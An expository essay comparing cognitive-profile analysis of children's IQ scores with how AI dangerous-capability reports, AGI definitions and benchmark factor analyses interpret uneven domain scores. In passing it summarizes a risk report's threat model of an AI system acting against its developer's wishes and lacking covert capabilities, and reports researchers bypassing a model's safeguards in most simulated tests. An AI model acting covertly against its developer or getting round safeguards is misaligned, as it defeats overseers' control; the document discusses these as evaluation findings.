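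Miciak, Taylor and colleagues (2016) simulated Hale and Fiorello's concordance-discordance method under a range of conditions in *Simulation of LD Identification Accuracy*. The median specificity was 98.8%, but the median sensitivity was only 49.1%, so the method typically missed about half of the children who met its own criteria. The median positive predictive value was 48.8%, ranging from 23.5% to 69.6%. Confirming each result with a second test improved accuracy inconsistently and only slightly. Averaging several tests raised accuracy by a mean of 2.0 percentage points, which the researchers didn't think justified the extra testing.

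Kranzler, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *Classification agreement analysis of Cross-Battery Assessment*, used real scores to check whether children with a cognitive weakness also had the academic weakness that should go with it. Specificity averaged 92%, sensitivity 21% and positive predictive value 34%. The low sensitivity alone is not a fair objection, because children can read badly for other reasons, such as poor teaching. The low positive predictive value is more of a problem, because it means about two thirds of the children with a cognitive weakness didn't have the expected academic weakness. If an academic weakness means a score below 85, about 16% of all children have one in any given subject, so a cognitive weakness roughly doubled the chance of having one.

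Defenders have three main replies to these studies.

The first objection, which Roman makes in *Optimizing Cross-Battery Assessment Procedures for Reading-Based Specific Learning Disorder Diagnosis*, is that Stuebing's team used the base rate for the general population, although examiners use these methods on referred children. This is a good objection to the low positive predictive values, which would be higher in a referred group. But a higher base rate would not change sensitivity, so the method would still miss the same proportion of children with a disability.

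Schneider, Flanagan and Niileksela, in *The effect of measurement error on the positive predictive value*, object to strict cutoffs. If the cutoff is 85, a child with a true score of 84 and an observed score of 86 counts as an error, although no teacher would notice the difference. In their simulation of 10 million cases, most errors had both scores close to the cutoff. They recommend a buffer zone around the cutoff, about as wide as a typical measurement error, in which small differences don't count as errors.

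A buffer zone better reflects the size of the errors, and examiners do well to use one in their reports. But a school still has to decide whether a child gets special education, and it may turn away a child just above the cutoff while accepting a nearly identical child just below it. The examiner could give more tests in close cases, but Miciak's results suggest that this would settle few of them.

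The third reply is about the definition of a learning disability. *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia* argues that the critics reject the definition in the major diagnostic manuals, which requires the difficulty to be specific and unexpected. They would count any lasting failure to respond to good reading instruction as a disability, once other causes are ruled out. Under the manuals' definition, an examiner needs some measure of the child's other abilities to tell whether the weakness is unexpected.

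This dispute also limits what the simulations can show, because they assume the PSW definition is valid and test only whether examiners can apply it accurately. Better tests would let examiners apply it accurately, but showing that it picks out a group of children who need different help from other poor readers would take evidence about what the profile predicts and which treatments work.

### Prediction beyond general ability

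In 1997 McDermott and Glutting tested how much subtest profiles could add to what an overall score predicts. They used two samples from the norming of intelligence tests, of 640 and 1,250 children, with data on school achievement, classroom learning habits and behavior during testing. They mainly used hierarchical regression, first predicting an outcome from general ability alone, then adding the subtest scores and measuring how much the prediction improved.

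Ipsative scores added no information beyond the ordinary subtest scores, which themselves added little beyond general ability. This was true even though the analyses favored the subtests by using the weights that best fit the data.

Index-level scores have a similar problem. McGill and Busse (2015) ran this kind of analysis on the Woodcock-Johnson, another widely used battery. General ability explained 55% of the variance in reading scores, and the broad abilities together explained another 6%. If reading scores were on the same scale as IQ, predictions from general ability alone would typically be off by about 10.1 points, and adding all the broad abilities would reduce that to about 9.4.

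Defenders such as Hale and Fiorello object to entering general ability first, because this credits it with everything it shares with the broad abilities. Since the general score is a combination of the same subtests, a researcher who entered the broad abilities first could make general ability look nearly useless. This is a strong objection to any claim that general ability causes children to read well. But the examiner already has the full-scale IQ and wants to know what the profile adds, and for that purpose it is right to enter general ability first.

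### Choosing a treatment

A profile that is a weak predictor could still help a teacher choose between methods, but only if children with different profiles respond differently to the same teaching. Psychologists call this an aptitude-by-treatment interaction.

The sample child's examiner suggested writing instructions down and using diagrams. Suppose a school tries this and the child improves. Written instructions might have helped any child in the class, in which case the profile contributed nothing. To test the profile, a researcher would take children with and without weak working memory and randomly assign half of each group to written instructions. The profile is useful for this choice only if the children with weak working memory benefit more than the others.

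Burns and colleagues (2016) combined the results of 37 studies in which researchers used test data to plan help with reading or mathematics. When the data came from tests of cognitive abilities, the average effect was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. It was 0.43 for tests of reading fluency and 0.48 for tests of phonological awareness, the ability to hear and manipulate the sounds in words. A teacher who wants to help a child read therefore seems better off testing reading skills than cognitive abilities.

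The studies differed in more than the type of test, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of test type. Most studies also used the scores to select children for help rather than to design that help, so the averages are weaker evidence about tailored teaching than they may seem.

A small study by Naglieri and Johnson in 2000 provides some more direct evidence. They taught children to think about how they approached arithmetic problems, and children with a weakness in planning improved considerably, much more than those without one. This is the kind of result that would support using profiles to guide treatment, but it needs a larger randomized trial before schools could rely on it.

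A correlation between a cognitive weakness and poor reading is not enough to justify treating the weakness. Beaujean and colleagues describe a study in which Watkins and others tested students' ability and achievement twice, about three years apart. Earlier reading was the best predictor of later reading. A model in which ability affected later achievement fit the data about as well as one in which achievement affected later ability. If reading more improves a child's vocabulary, a low Verbal Comprehension score could result from the reading problem.

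### The clinical defense

Kaufman, Flanagan, Hale and Naglieri disagree about which scores to use, but they share an objection to most of this research. They argue that studies of fixed patterns leave out the step in which the examiner checks each hypothesis against classroom work, history and other tests.

They also argue that group studies hide differences between individuals. Suppose half of all poor readers have weak working memory and the other half process information slowly. The group averages would show two mild weaknesses that describe nobody well, and neither pattern would identify more than half of the group. This could explain why so many profiles have low sensitivity, but it doesn't explain their low positive predictive values. If weak working memory caused reading problems, most children with that weakness should read badly, even if many other children read badly for different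 reasons.

Combining evidence can help. If the teacher's complaint about forgotten instructions already puts the sample child's chance of ADHD at 30%, the Cognitive Proficiency score would raise it to about 46%, assuming the two are independent. They probably aren't, since both may reflect the same trouble with remembering instructions, so the real increase would be smaller.

Maki, Kranzler and Moody (2022), in *Dual discrepancy/consistency pattern of strengths and weaknesses method*, tested how well 343 school psychologists combine evidence. The psychologists read cases with test scores and other information, such as teacher reports, observations and results of earlier help, then decided whether each child had a learning disability under Flanagan's method.

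The psychologists made the correct decision 97.5% of the time when both the scores and the other information clearly indicated a disability, but only 65.6% of the time over all the cases. They did worse when the scores didn't meet the criteria, and when the other information was ambiguous or pointed away from a disability. Those with more experience of the method made less accurate decisions, and confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy.

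Confirmation bias would produce this pattern. People with this bias look for evidence that supports what they already believe and explain away the rest, so they do best when all the evidence supports their belief. But some of the cases were harder, and a general readiness to diagnose would produce similar results. The psychologists also worked from written summaries and couldn't ask further questions or give another test, as they could with a real child. Even so, the defense depends on examiners rejecting hypotheses that the other evidence doesn't support, and these psychologists often failed to do so.

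Research on other kinds of clinical judgment supports the same conclusion. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or fixed rule. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. An examiner can notice things that no formula includes, such as a child being ill on the day of the test, but experts tend to weigh the same evidence differently from one case to the next.

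Flexible rules make it easier to keep a favored hypothesis. In Flanagan's method, a score below 90 can count as a weakness, but Beaujean and colleagues note that Flanagan's team used clinical judgment to treat a mathematics fluency score of 89 as a strength in one published case. A subtest score of 8 can also correspond to anything from 88 to 92 on the IQ scale, so the same result can fall on either side of the cutoff. Beaujean and colleagues argue that a method with this much discretion is exploratory. It can suggest why a child is struggling, but other evidence has to confirm that the child has a disability.

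Naglieri's answer is to build better scales. Naglieri and Otero (2024), in *PASS Theory of Intelligence and Its Measurement Using the Cognitive Assessment System*, argue that tests like Wechsler's grew out of early practical tests and have no proper theory behind them. Their test measures four processes based on the work of the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria: planning, attention, simultaneous processing (combining parts into a whole) and successive processing (handling things in order). The full test has three subtests for each process, so no scale depends on a single task.

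A theory gives an examiner better reasons for naming an ability, which Kaufman admits the older subtest method lacked. But a weakness on a theory-based scale can still be common and harmless. *Applying the Discrepancy Consistency Method on CAS-2* (Georgiou, Sergiou and Charalambous, 2024) reports the results of using Naglieri's method with 438 sixth-grade children in Cyprus. Of these children, 31.5% had a "PASS disorder", meaning a weakness in one of the four processes, but only 8% to 10% of the full sample had an academic disorder as well. About seven in ten of the children with the cognitive "disorder" therefore had no academic one. The researchers report similar figures from North American studies. They used the brief version of the test, which has only one subtest per process, and the full version might do better.

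## What dangerous-capability reports infer from uneven domain scores

When a child's working memory score is low, a school psychologist usually wants to know why. A company that tests an AI model for dangerous abilities only needs to know whether it can release the model and with what restrictions, and it can often answer that one domain at a time. Differences between domain scores matter more to readers who use them for other purposes, such as comparing countries or predicting when AI will match people.

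### Domains, tests and thresholds

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the steps the developer will take if a model has them. They report their findings about particular models in system cards or risk reports. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for much the same domains, and a 2025 revision added harmful manipulation.

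Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, came with new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The report is organized mainly around threat models, or accounts of how a particular harm could come about. In one, an AI system acts against its developer's wishes in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic argues for its conclusion about this threat model with eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Test scores can support such a claim, but so can monitoring and experience with earlier models.

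The tests vary between domains. In biology, testers ask the model expert-level questions about laboratory work, or check whether people do better with its help than without it. In AI research, they give it programming and research tasks, and developers also estimate how much their models speed up their own staff.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a detailed example from cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 is a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. Another, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

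CAISI asked the model sensitive biological questions and recorded whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. These results therefore measure willingness to answer and can't be directly compared with the cyber scores, which measure skill.

### Four kinds of claim

Most statements in these reports are level claims, which compare a model's performance in one domain with a standard. The standard may be a threshold in a framework or the performance of other models, as when CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cyber. The model's scores in other domains don't affect such a claim.

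Level claims still aren't easy to make. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how two well-informed groups can disagree about one. METR, an organization that tests AI models and assesses their risks, had access to a private version of the report and other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" for AI research. Settling that question would require better evidence about AI research or a clearer threshold, and the models' biology scores would not help.

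Decision claims are about what the developer should do or has done. When Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, it gave the model only to trusted defenders at first (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). A high level in one domain was enough for that decision. The same researchers' concern about Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is also about one domain. The model combines strong hacking ability with weak safeguards, which the researchers could bypass in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

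Difference claims are rare in these reports. CAISI's summary describes GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as "similar to that of GPT-5.2", from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities as "similar to that of Opus 4.6", from February 2026. This is the closest CAISI comes to saying that the model is better at hacking than at other things, but both are level claims, and the difference between them is the reader's inference.

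Causal claims explain why a model is strong or weak in a particular area. Z.ai claimed in its announcement of GLM-5.3 that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the stage in which a developer trains an existing base model further to make it better at particular tasks. Z.ai has better grounds for its claim than an examiner who blames a child's poor reading on working memory, because it built both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and reports that they have the same base. The examiner can't compare two versions of the same child that differ in only one respect. However, outsiders can't easily check Z.ai's claim, and it doesn't identify which part of post-training helped.

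Only causal claims and claims about differences between domain scores rely on the same inference that a clinician makes from a subtest profile. Developers and government testers mostly avoid claims about differences, so other people reading their tables are more likely to make the error.

### Comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5

In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 21.4% on ExploitBench. ExploitBench is the harder test. Every model with a score on both did far worse on it, including Claude Mythos Preview, which had the highest ExploitBench score. GLM-5.2's uneven scores could therefore easily be misread as showing that it is good at science and bad at hacking.

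Comparing GLM-5.2 with the same rival on each test is fairer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat it by 4.1 percentage points on GPQA and by 19.3 on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.2 still looks much weaker at hacking. But percentage points are misleading here too, because there is little room for a gap near the top of the scale. CAISI's statistical method avoids this problem by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

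The method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for analyzing exams. CAISI's version gives each AI model one ability level and each task one difficulty level, and the chance of success depends only on the distance between them:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On the scale in CAISI's charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 91% of the time if it gained 400 points.

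The next table treats each score as a chance of success and compares the two models' odds. If GLM-5.2 were equally far behind in everything, the last column would be roughly constant.

| Domain | Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points | GPT-5.5's odds ÷ GLM-5.2's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 | 2.5 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 | 3.7 |
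| Software | PortBench | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 | 5.0 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74.5% | 79.0% | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Science | GPQA | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 | 2.0 |

As ratios, the gaps on GPQA and ExploitBench are nearly the same, 2.0 and 2.5, although in points they are 4 and 19. The ratios still vary, and the highest (PortBench) and one of the lowest (SWE-Bench Verified) both come from software. CAISI's standard errors are much too small to explain that difference. A likelier reason is that CAISI wrote PortBench and kept it private, while SWE-Bench Verified is public, so developers may have trained their models on its problems or similar ones. A reader with only the SWE-Bench score would conclude that GLM-5.2 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in software, while one with only the PortBench score would conclude that software was GLM-5.2's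 worst domain.

CAISI's overall scale also can't represent a profile, because it gives each model a single ability level. CAISI therefore fits a second scale to the cyber tests alone. Points on the two scales aren't comparable, so for each scale CAISI finds an earlier model with about the same level, then compares the release dates of those earlier models.

### Are open-weight models especially weak at hacking?

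Many analysts use dates in the same way to describe how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model about three months behind overall on December 3. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cyber at six to seven months, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Together, the two figures suggest that open-weight models are particularly weak at hacking.

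They describe different models, though. Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scored 337 on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Epoch AI's figure is for GLM-5.3. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts that model's score on a cyber index at 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). As Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's model came out on October 23, a week after Epoch AI published its estimate, and the company released the weights later still.

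The dates matter because a lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither its score nor Fable 5.1's had changed. Epoch AI made its comparison about two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. At the time of the announcement, the cyber lag would have been four to five months.

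The overall gap may also have been much wider in October than in December. An earlier Kimi model, K3, came out in July and was 95 days behind when its weights appeared. If no open-weight model had overtaken it, Raschka's method would have given an overall gap of about six months in mid-October, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for cyber. GLM-5.3 may have made the true gap smaller, but much of the apparent weakness in hacking could still come from measuring one gap just before a major release and the other just after it.

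The choice of tests can also shift the result by months. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. That difference is about as large as the one between Raschka's figure and Epoch AI's. A cyber index that relied more on private tests than the general index did would show a longer lag even if open models were no weaker at hacking than at other tasks.

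Lags in months also depend on how fast the closed models are improving. Suppose an open-weight model is 6 points behind closed models in each of two domains. If closed models gain 2 points a month in the first domain and 1 point a month in the second, the lag is three months in the first and six in the second, even though the deficit is the same. Finding a specific weakness would require comparing the deficits in ability as well as the lags.

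Small errors in GLM-5.3's score would not change Epoch AI's estimate much. Closed models went from 157 to 165 on the cyber index between March and April, so if the true score were 3 points lower or 5 points higher, the matching date would still fall in March or April. But Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model matched closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more of its own estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models, including one for a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

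| Who estimated it, and when (2026) | Open-weight model | Domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best models since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Open-weight models as a group | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
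| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, November 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | about 2 months |
| Raschka, December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | about 3 months |

The two CAISI rows are the best comparison in the table, because they share the same model, testers and statistical method. They point the other way, with GLM-5.2 about two months *less* far behind in cyber than overall. CAISI's four cyber tests are among the 15 in its overall scale, which probably makes the difference look a little smaller than it is. But two months is a small difference, and lags measured this way move in jumps because the matching date is always a model's release date.

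Epoch AI's own figures, which put open-weight models 4 months behind closed models overall and 6 to 7 months behind in cyber, give more support to the idea of a cyber weakness, but the first is an average over several months and the second is for a single day. A weakness in hacking would also be odd for GLM-5.3 in particular, since Z.ai announced it as a model with "emergent cyber capabilities". This evidence isn't enough to tell whether open-weight models are worse at hacking than at other things. To show that they are, a test would have to compare one open-weight model with the same closed models on the same day, use equally private tests in every domain, and find a difference larger than the error in the two lags.

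None of this weakens the claim about level. If the best downloadable model in October could do what the best closed models did in March or April, defenders need to prepare for attackers with that ability, whatever the model's other scores.

### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

Explicit claims about differences between scores are easier to find in research on general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as "a well-educated adult". It bases its measurements on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which also underlies the WISC-V indexes. One of its 33 authors is Kevin McGrew, who helped develop cross-battery assessment for children.

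The researchers chose ten broad abilities and weighted each at 10%. They divided each ability into narrower ones, such as induction or reading comprehension, and adapted tasks for them from human tests. An AI system earns points for the tasks it can do, and a total of 100% means AGI. The last column below gives GPT-5's ipsative scores, which show how far each of its ability scores is from its own average of 5.7.

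| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5's distance from its own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +3.3 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4.3 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +4.3 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +1.3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | −1.7 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | −5.7 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | −1.7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | −1.7 |
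| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +0.3 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | −2.7 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 | |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged" and say that current systems have "critical deficits in foundational cognitive machinery", especially in storing long-term memories. Both models are now old, but the method is still interesting because it closely resembles what an examiner does with a child.

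The zero for memory storage is convincing. It is as far as possible from the 10 for mathematics, and it has an independent explanation, since the models' parameters don't change when people use them. An IQ examiner almost never has a gap that wide or a cause that well understood.

GPT-4's 2 out of 10 for working memory is harder to interpret. Eight of the ten points are for tasks with sounds or images, which GPT-4 could not process, and it got both points available for text tasks. Its low score therefore reflects this input limitation, which also explains its zeros in visual and auditory processing. Someone who took the "working memory" label at face value would count the same limitation in three domains and mistake it for poor memory in one of them.

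The paper also makes causal claims like those an examiner might make about a child. It attributes GPT-4's difficulty with long documents and careful proofreading partly to "imprecise working memory", although GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text. The working memory tasks may have been too easy to reveal the problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's better handling of long texts appears in its reading score instead. But in that case, their evidence for imprecise working memory is the same reading difficulty it is supposed to explain.

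The scale is another difficulty, because ten points in mathematics and four in visual processing are comparable only if the two sets of tasks are equally demanding for a well-educated adult. One of the sample mathematics problems requires integral calculus, which many such adults have forgotten or never learned. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI (2026)* proposes a better standard, which is to give the same tasks to a sample of people and compare an AI system with them on each of ten mental faculties, for example by checking whether the system scores above the median. This would resemble Wechsler's norms, although the comparison group would still be people and not other AI systems.

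Even the total score depends on how much unevenness should count. In a simple average, GPT-5's mathematics score offsets its lack of memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* instead varies an exponent that controls how heavily low scores weigh in the total. With an exponent of 1, the total is the ordinary average, 57%. With 0.5, it falls to 49%, and at 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any ability is zero. The argument for penalizing unevenness is that a person with an extreme deficit in one ability usually has trouble functioning. As when schools use patterns of strengths and weaknesses, the shape of the profile then directly affects the conclusion, so errors in individual scores matter more.

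The most general criticism comes from *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to compare five families of AGI definition and a sixth position that rejects yes-or-no verdicts. The claim that AGI had already arrived held only under definitions based on task performance, and the psychometric approach did not support it. Aguilera Briones argues that these definitions measure different quantities, so more test results wouldn't settle the dispute. A phrase like "better than the average human" also leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much help and effort.

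This is a reasonable objection to treating 57% as a distance from AGI. It is a weaker objection to the profile, which could be informative even if nobody agreed on what AGI meant. Aguilera Briones also chose and scored the definitions alone, and accepts that other people need to repeat the work. A more basic concern about the profile is that the ten abilities may not be separate in AI models, because psychologists derived them from differences between people.

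## Whether AI test domains measure separate abilities

Researchers can find out which abilities are separate in AI models by running a factor analysis on a table with one row per model and one column per test. Some models should do well on biology and badly on hacking, or the reverse, if the two are separate abilities. If the same models score highest on both, the two tests may largely measure the same thing.

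Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general ability" in this sense refers to correlations between test scores, not to how many things a model can do. One model's top marks on every test can't show whether those tests measure one ability or twenty, because that depends on how other models score.

### Factor analysis with models in place of people

Many studies of AI models include only 30 to 100 models, while the WISC-R norm sample had 2,200 children. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) included more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard for open models, but many entries on such leaderboards are modified copies of the same few base models. Even models from different companies share much of their training text. A sample of 4,000 models can therefore contain much less independent information than a sample of 4,000 children.

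Models also differ widely in size and age, which alone can create a general factor. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both every year. If release date accounts for 3 units of variance in each score and everything else for 1 unit, the scores will correlate at 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 across all models, but not at all among models released on the same day. Similarly, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size among children of different ages, because both increase with age. Wechsler's norms avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age.

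Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The category makes only a small difference. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of model release dates inflates these correlations. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

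Early factor studies found different numbers of abilities. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) across 29 language models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor across 591 models, and this factor correlated with model size at about 0.6.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject categories. Readers often treat the category scores as a profile of a model's abilities. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) checked whether the categories measure separate abilities.

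They used only the multiple-choice questions without images, about a fifth of the exam, and gave them to 37 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to Claude Opus 4.7. They kept the 29 models that gave usable answers to at least 95% of the questions, then dropped the 85 questions that all 29 got wrong. On average, the models answered 17% of the remaining 428 questions correctly.

Ordinary factor analysis fails when there are many more questions than models, so the researchers used four simpler measures. To see what results chance would produce, they also simulated exams of the same size in which a single ability determined each model's probability of answering each question correctly.

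The first measure assigns each question a position based on which models got it right. If physics were a separate ability, physics questions would tend to lie close together, because the same models would get them right. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the questions' positions along the three main dimensions. In the simulated exams with a single ability, they explained 3.1% on average, and only a value above 4.2% would have counted as evidence of separate abilities.

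The second measure gave a similar result. After the researchers removed the general factor, questions from the same subject correlated only 0.004 more than questions from different subjects. The third measure correlated the models' abilities in the four largest subjects with their overall ability. The correlations were 0.81 to 0.87, about as high as a single ability would produce with so few models. However, this measure often fails to detect real differences.

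Sharma and colleagues also simulated exams with two or three separate abilities, to check whether their negative result could have come from a method that misses real effects. The table shows how often two of their measures detected the separation. A range means the rate depended on the number of abilities.

| Correlation between the simulated abilities | Detected by the clustering of questions | Detected by the models' rankings in each subject |
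|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (one ability) | 5% (false alarms) | 5% (false alarms) |
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 13–14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80–97% |

The clustering measure would therefore probably have detected separate abilities that correlated at 0.8 or less, but it could easily have missed ones that correlated at 0.9.

The fourth measure contradicts the others. For each pair of subjects, the researchers ranked the models by accuracy in both and correlated the two rankings. The median correlation was 0.43. If the exam measured a single ability, the median would have been about 0.68 rather than 1, because short sets of questions rank models imprecisely. Only 0.6% of the simulated single-ability exams had a median as low as 0.43. Dividing 0.43 by 0.68 roughly corrects for the imprecision and suggests that the underlying abilities correlate at about 0.6. That would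 make them more separate than most of the broad abilities in the WISC-V.

But if the subjects were that separate, the clustering measure would almost certainly have detected it. The conflict is unlikely to be due to luck, since the chance that at least one of four measures would be this extreme is at most about 2.4%. The exam may measure several abilities that don't match its subject labels. Suppose some questions test recall of obscure facts and others test calculation, and each subject has a different mix. The models' rankings would then change from subject to subject, but the questions wouldn't cluster by subject. The researchers acknowledge that their methods would miss abilities of this kind.

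The 0.68 standard may also be too high. The simulated models' abilities followed a normal distribution, while most of the real models were bunched together, with a few far above or below the rest. Models with similar abilities easily swap places in a ranking, which would lower the correlation even if all the domains measured only one ability.

A repeat of the analysis with 36 models was inconclusive. Subject labels explained 4.3% of the variation, but the researchers didn't calculate how much they would explain by chance with 36 models, and several of the added models were missing many answers in particular subjects.

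The study is fairly good evidence against treating the eight subject scores as measures of eight separate abilities, at least on these questions. It is much weaker evidence that the exam measures only one ability. It provides the least evidence about the strongest models, because the questions distinguish best between models of middling ability. Only two or three of the 29 models were in the upper range where precision drops sharply, and newer models would probably be there too.

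### Economic benchmarks

Tests of paid work are more likely than exam subjects to measure a separate ability, because a model has to carry out many steps with tools instead of answering one question. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard as of July 2026. Four were economic, covering professional assignments, work in a computer terminal, banking procedures and the use of software tools. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once.

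Zhu first calculated the principal component, the weighted sum of the twelve scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. It accounted for 79.4% of the total. If all twelve tests correlated equally with one another, they would have to correlate at about 0.78 to give that figure:

first component's share = [1 + (number of tests − 1) × correlation] ÷ number of tests

The ten main WISC-V subtests correlate at about 0.38 on average, so the same formula gives a first component that explains about 44% of the variance. AI models' scores therefore look much more one-dimensional than children's, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the children's scores are adjusted for age and the models' scores aren't.

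Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' scores on the general factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, this estimate is very uncertain, and the true change could be anywhere from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. An earlier study by Kearns, on which Zhu's was based, adjusted for model size instead of date, which lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The general factor partly reflects progress over time, but neither adjustment eliminated it.

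Zhu then tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. For the structural test, Zhu looked for a factor specific to those benchmarks, and for the predictive test, Zhu checked whether several factors could predict a hidden economic score better than a single average.

The second component failed the structural test. Its value was 0.91, and it needed at least 1.57 to be larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped together, but the group also included a penalized knowledge quiz and another set of coding tasks. The factors also correlated with one another at up to 0.72.

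Three factors predicted economic benchmark scores better than a simple average did. Zhu hid one of the four economic benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of those eleven explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. On the IQ scale, the typical error would fall from about 7.1 points to 6.5. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the four economic benchmarks.

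The two tests give different results because they require effects of very different sizes. The second component would have to be about 70% larger to pass the structural test. With 96 configurations, the predictive test can detect a gain of a few percent. Similarly, in children, broad abilities slightly improve predictions of reading even though general ability dominates the scores.

Zhu concludes that leaderboards should report the benchmarks separately, because a single index misses some useful information. That seems right, but the result is poor evidence for a distinct ability to do paid work. The three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks at least as much. Some of the gain may also come from weighting the tests better than a plain average does, which wouldn't require a second ability. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall,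 the average predicted better than the three factors.

### Factors that reflect a company or a choice of tests

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests, including video, games and computer-aided design. The first component accounts for about half of the variance, and the second is barely larger than chance would produce. Models score high on the second component if they are good at operating computers and doing long tasks but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics.

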